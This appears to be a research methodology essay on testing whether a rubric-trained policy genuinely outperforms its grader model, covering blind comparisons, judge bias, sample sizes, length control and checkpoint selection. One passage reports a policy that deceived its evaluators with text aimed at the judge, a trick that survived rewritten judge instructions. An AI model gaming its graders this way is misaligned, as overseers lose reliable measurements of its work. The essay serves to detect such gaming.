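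The main comparison gives both models only the question, since that is all the policy will have in use. A useful second comparison also gives GPT-4o-mini general advice about what a good answer contains. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) condenses physicians' rubrics into 29 general criteria, such as staying faithful to the patient's reported results. A model picks the criteria relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. If GPT-4o-mini matches the policy when given such criteria, training may have improved the policy's knowledge of what evaluators want, which a user could have given GPT-4o-mini in a paragraph, rather than its medical ability.

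GPT-4o-mini should also answer with the full rubric for each question in its prompt, so that the policy is compared with a model that has all the information behind the training reward. If the policy loses, one can't conclude that it has surpassed the grader and rubric combined, but it may still have surpassed the grader alone, because the rubric may state the right dose outright. GPT-4o-mini should also be allowed to write 16 answers and pick one, because beating its single attempts doesn't show that the policy can beat its best work.

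### Keeping the training rubric out of the result

The policy may get a higher rubric score than GPT-4o-mini only because it trained on such rubrics and GPT-4o-mini did not. Using the training grader for the evaluation makes this problem worse. *Rubricon* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the grader in both training and the final evaluation. That was reasonable because the study compared policies trained on rubrics from different generators, and every policy had the same opportunity to learn the grader's habits. In a comparison between a policy and its grader model, only the policy has had that opportunity.

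Yang's group tested its policies on physicians' rubrics instead of the 29 criteria used in training, to avoid this kind of circularity. This only partly works, because the 29 criteria came from rubrics of the same kind. The group's other test set, CSEDB, is more independent because its questions and rubric design are different.

A stricter approach is to evaluate without a rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite search queries. One reward measured only whether the search found the answer. Another added a rubric score, using criteria the researchers drew from experts' comments on about 100 rewrites. After training, a separate model answered about 9,000 questions using the search results. Two judge models not used in training, OpenCompass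 and Mistral-7B, then rated the answers from 1 to 10. The judges received the correct answer but no rubric.

With three search results per question, the average rating, rescaled to 0–1, rose from 0.7432 without the rubric reward to as much as 0.7554 with it. All three versions of the rubric reward scored higher than the search-only reward with both judges, so the improvement was not limited to the training grader's scores. But the gain was only about an eighth of a point on the ten-point scale. The study didn't test whether the policy had surpassed its grader, because the grader model never rewrote the queries itself. Running the grader's own rewrites through the same search and answering steps would have tested that.

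### Comparing answers blind

For each prompt, evaluators should see the policy's answer and GPT-4o-mini's in random order, with the same formatting and no model names, and say which is better overall or call a tie. Model judges should see each pair in both orders, since many of them favour the answer in a particular position. These steps prevent a preference for a model, or for the first answer on the page, from looking like a difference in quality.

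Someone should also read a sample of answers before the comparison starts, because better judge instructions are no substitute for doing so. When Liu and colleagues discovered that their policy was deceiving its judges, they rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B. If an answer contains text meant to influence the evaluator, the developer can remove that text and judge what remains.

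### Choosing and checking evaluators

Model judges should come from different families than the policy and the grader. In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues measured a judge's bias toward each model that wrote answers by subtracting the experts' average verdict from the judge's. As a judge, GPT-4.1-nano underrated o3's answers by 14.5 percentage points and Grok 4's by 0.7, so two models with equally good answers could appear almost 14 points apart. The developer can run the same check on a sample of the policy's and GPT-4o-mini's answers that experts have also graded.

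Whether a difference is statistically significant can still depend on which independent judge is used. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to compare research reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems on 65 questions. Both judges scored Google's system higher, but the difference was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). A developer who reported only one judge could therefore claim either a clear win or no clear difference, depending on the judge.

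In an expert field, the evaluators must include experts, because models can share an error that an expert would catch. How much model judges can add depends on how well they agree with experts, which varies a lot between studies. Arora and colleagues (2025), who created HealthBench, measured a macro-F1 of 0.709 between physicians' verdicts and those of GPT-4.1, the benchmark's usual grader. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another, on 82,500 verdicts from each group. The automated grader in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, while the physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues.

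These figures don't transfer easily to a new policy. The grader that scored 0.930 judged answers from only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, also on one model's answers. Agreement was lower in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), where experts gave the same rating as the judge 80.1% of the time on 12 selected cases. A policy trained for thousands of updates to produce answers that graders score highly is harder to grade accurately than an ordinary model. The developer should therefore measure agreement on the policy's own answers.

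Agreement on rubric items also doesn't show that a judge can tell which of two answers is better. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority vote of three model judges matched the experts' majority vote on which research plan was better only 69.2% of the time (kappa 0.30). Agreement was higher on whether a plan met the requirements (78–84%) than on whether it would be clear how to carry it out (50–66%). Model judges may therefore be worst at noticing the drawbacks of rubric training, such as plans that are needlessly hard to follow. Evaluations with and without a rubric can even favour different policies, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

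Experts disagree too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) ranked the same clinical notes using different clinicians' rubrics. The median rank correlation (tau) between two clinicians' rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Without ties, two such rankings would order a pair of notes the same way about 69% to 79% of the time. One expert's preference is therefore weak evidence, so it is better to have three experts judge each pair and use the majority.

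### How many comparisons to make

A policy can win 12 of 20 comparisons by luck, so the developer should work out the sample size before collecting any judgments. If the policy truly wins a share $p$ of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, the number of such comparisons needed to distinguish $p$ from 50% is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

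The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). For a true win rate of 60%,

$$n = \frac{(0.98 + 0.41)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 194$$

If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, this takes about 243 prompts. The policy then has to win about 57% of the non-tied comparisons for the result to be significant. A smaller test can easily miss a real lead, so a non-significant result does not show that the two models are equally good. With 65 comparisons, for example, the test has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 67%.

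Unreliable judges raise the number sharply. Suppose experts would prefer the policy 60% of the time, and a model judge agrees with them on 69.2% of pairs, with errors equally likely in both directions. The judge will prefer the policy in

$$0.6 \times 0.692 + 0.4 \times 0.308 \approx 53.8\%$$

of comparisons, and it takes about 1,330 of them to distinguish that from 50%. Extra comparisons only reduce the noise. If the judge's errors favour one of the models, for instance because it likes long answers, more comparisons will only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

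The comparisons also have to be independent, which usually means one per prompt. Having three experts judge the same pair makes that comparison more reliable, but it is still one comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that verdicts on different criteria for the same answer aren't independent either. Their 65 questions had 931 criteria, and treating each criterion as a separate observation would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

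Expert judging may be more affordable than it seems. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, scoring cost about $1.50 per task per expert. At that rate, three experts could judge 243 prompts for about $1,100. Comparing long medical answers without a rubric would probably cost more, and experts comparing research plans may need most of an hour per pair.

### Adjusting for length

Rubric training often makes answers several times longer, and evaluators may prefer a longer answer because it looks more thorough. Unless the comparison controls for length, a policy that has only learned to write more can appear to have surpassed its grader.

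The size of the effect depends on the model and the evaluation. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to be less verbose on ProfBench, its answers became 30.7% shorter and its score fell by only 3.0 points. A more verbose setting made the answers 32.4% longer and raised the score by 1.1 points. These changes in length are modest, and they come from a strong model on a rubric-based test, so we can't infer from them how evaluators without a rubric would react to answers four times as long.

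The simplest control is to ask GPT-4o-mini for answers about as long as the policy's, and in a second round to ask the policy for answers as short as GPT-4o-mini's usual ones. With enough comparisons, the developer can also estimate the effect of length statistically:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log\frac{L_{\text{policy}}}{L_{\text{grader}}}$$

Here $p$ is the policy's chance of winning a comparison, and each $L$ is the length of an answer. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so $a$ alone determines the win rate. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the policy wins 55% of comparisons when the answers are equally long and 63% when its answers are twice as long.

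This estimate is unreliable if the policy's answers are almost always longer, because few pairs then have similar lengths. It can also overcorrect by removing credit the policy deserves when an answer is longer because it includes a warning about bleeding. The developer should therefore report the win rate both with and without the adjustment.

### Repeating the test during training

Testing only the last checkpoint can miss a policy that surpassed its grader halfway through training and then got worse. Testing many checkpoints and reporting the best one can produce a false win. If policy and grader were equally good, ten independent two-sided tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant win for the policy about 22% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint still inflates its score. It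 is safer to choose a checkpoint with one set of prompts and run the final test on another.

Repeated tests can also check the stronger claim that a policy keeps improving after its grader can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. At each checkpoint, experts compare the policy's new answers with those from an earlier checkpoint, and the grader judges the same pairs using the training rubric. If experts keep preferring the newer answers while the grader agrees with them no more often than chance, the results support the claim. If the grader still picks the experts' choice well above half the time, the policy may be improving in ways the grader can still recognize.

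*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains part of such a test. Two of its authors checked the training grader's verdicts on 100 of the policy's answers, taken evenly from steps 20 to 200, and agreed with 89.3% of 664 verdicts. Sampling throughout training is the right design, but it leaves only about 66 verdicts per checkpoint, so the grader could have become noticeably worse towards the end without changing the overall figure much.

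### When the policy may exceed the experts

Expert preferences stop being a good test when the policy knows things the experts don't. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation with people who weren't experts in the subject. In one experiment, 192 participants discussed difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both options made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In another experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

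Recchia's group also reanalysed an earlier study in which people had supervised a model more successfully. Those people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Experts judging a very capable policy could be in the same position as these participants. Hiding which model wrote an answer prevents experts from deferring to the model's reputation, but a fluent, well-argued mistake can still convince them.

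Alternatively, the developer can compare the policy and the grader on outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify every step, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. In chemistry, a laboratory can try both models' proposed syntheses and measure the yields. For diagnosis, the developer can use past cases that a biopsy later settled, provided neither model could have seen the results in training.

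Treatment advice is harder to test, because medical records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If the policy recommends a different treatment, the developer may need a clinical trial to find out whether the policy was right. To test research plans, the developer could carry out both models' plans for a random sample of prompts, but this might take months.

No later event can show which advice was best for a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. On questions like this, the developer can claim that experts preferred the policy's answers to the grader's, but not that the policy's judgment is better than the experts'.

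### The test in brief

| Step | What it needs | Counts for the claim | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the grader's answers | The same prompts, with and without criteria | Policy beats the grader's well-prompted answers | Policy beats only the untrained policy |
| Leave out the training rubric | Judgments of whole answers | Policy wins without the rubric | Policy wins only on rubric score |
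| Compare blind | Hidden names, random order, a sample read by a person | Policy wins on content | Wins depend on order or on text aimed at the judge |
| Check the evaluators | Three experts per pair, judges from other model families | Experts prefer the policy | Only model judges prefer it |
| Make enough comparisons | About 194 without ties, for a 60% win rate | Win rate clearly above 50% | Win rate clearly below 50%; otherwise undecided |
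| Control for length | Answers of similar length | Lead remains | Lead disappears |
| Repeat during training | Separate prompts for the final test | Lead holds on new prompts | Lead appears only at a hand-picked checkpoint |
| Check outcomes, if experts may be outmatched | Proofs, experiments or settled cases | Policy is right more often than the grader | Experts prefer the policy, but it is right no more often |
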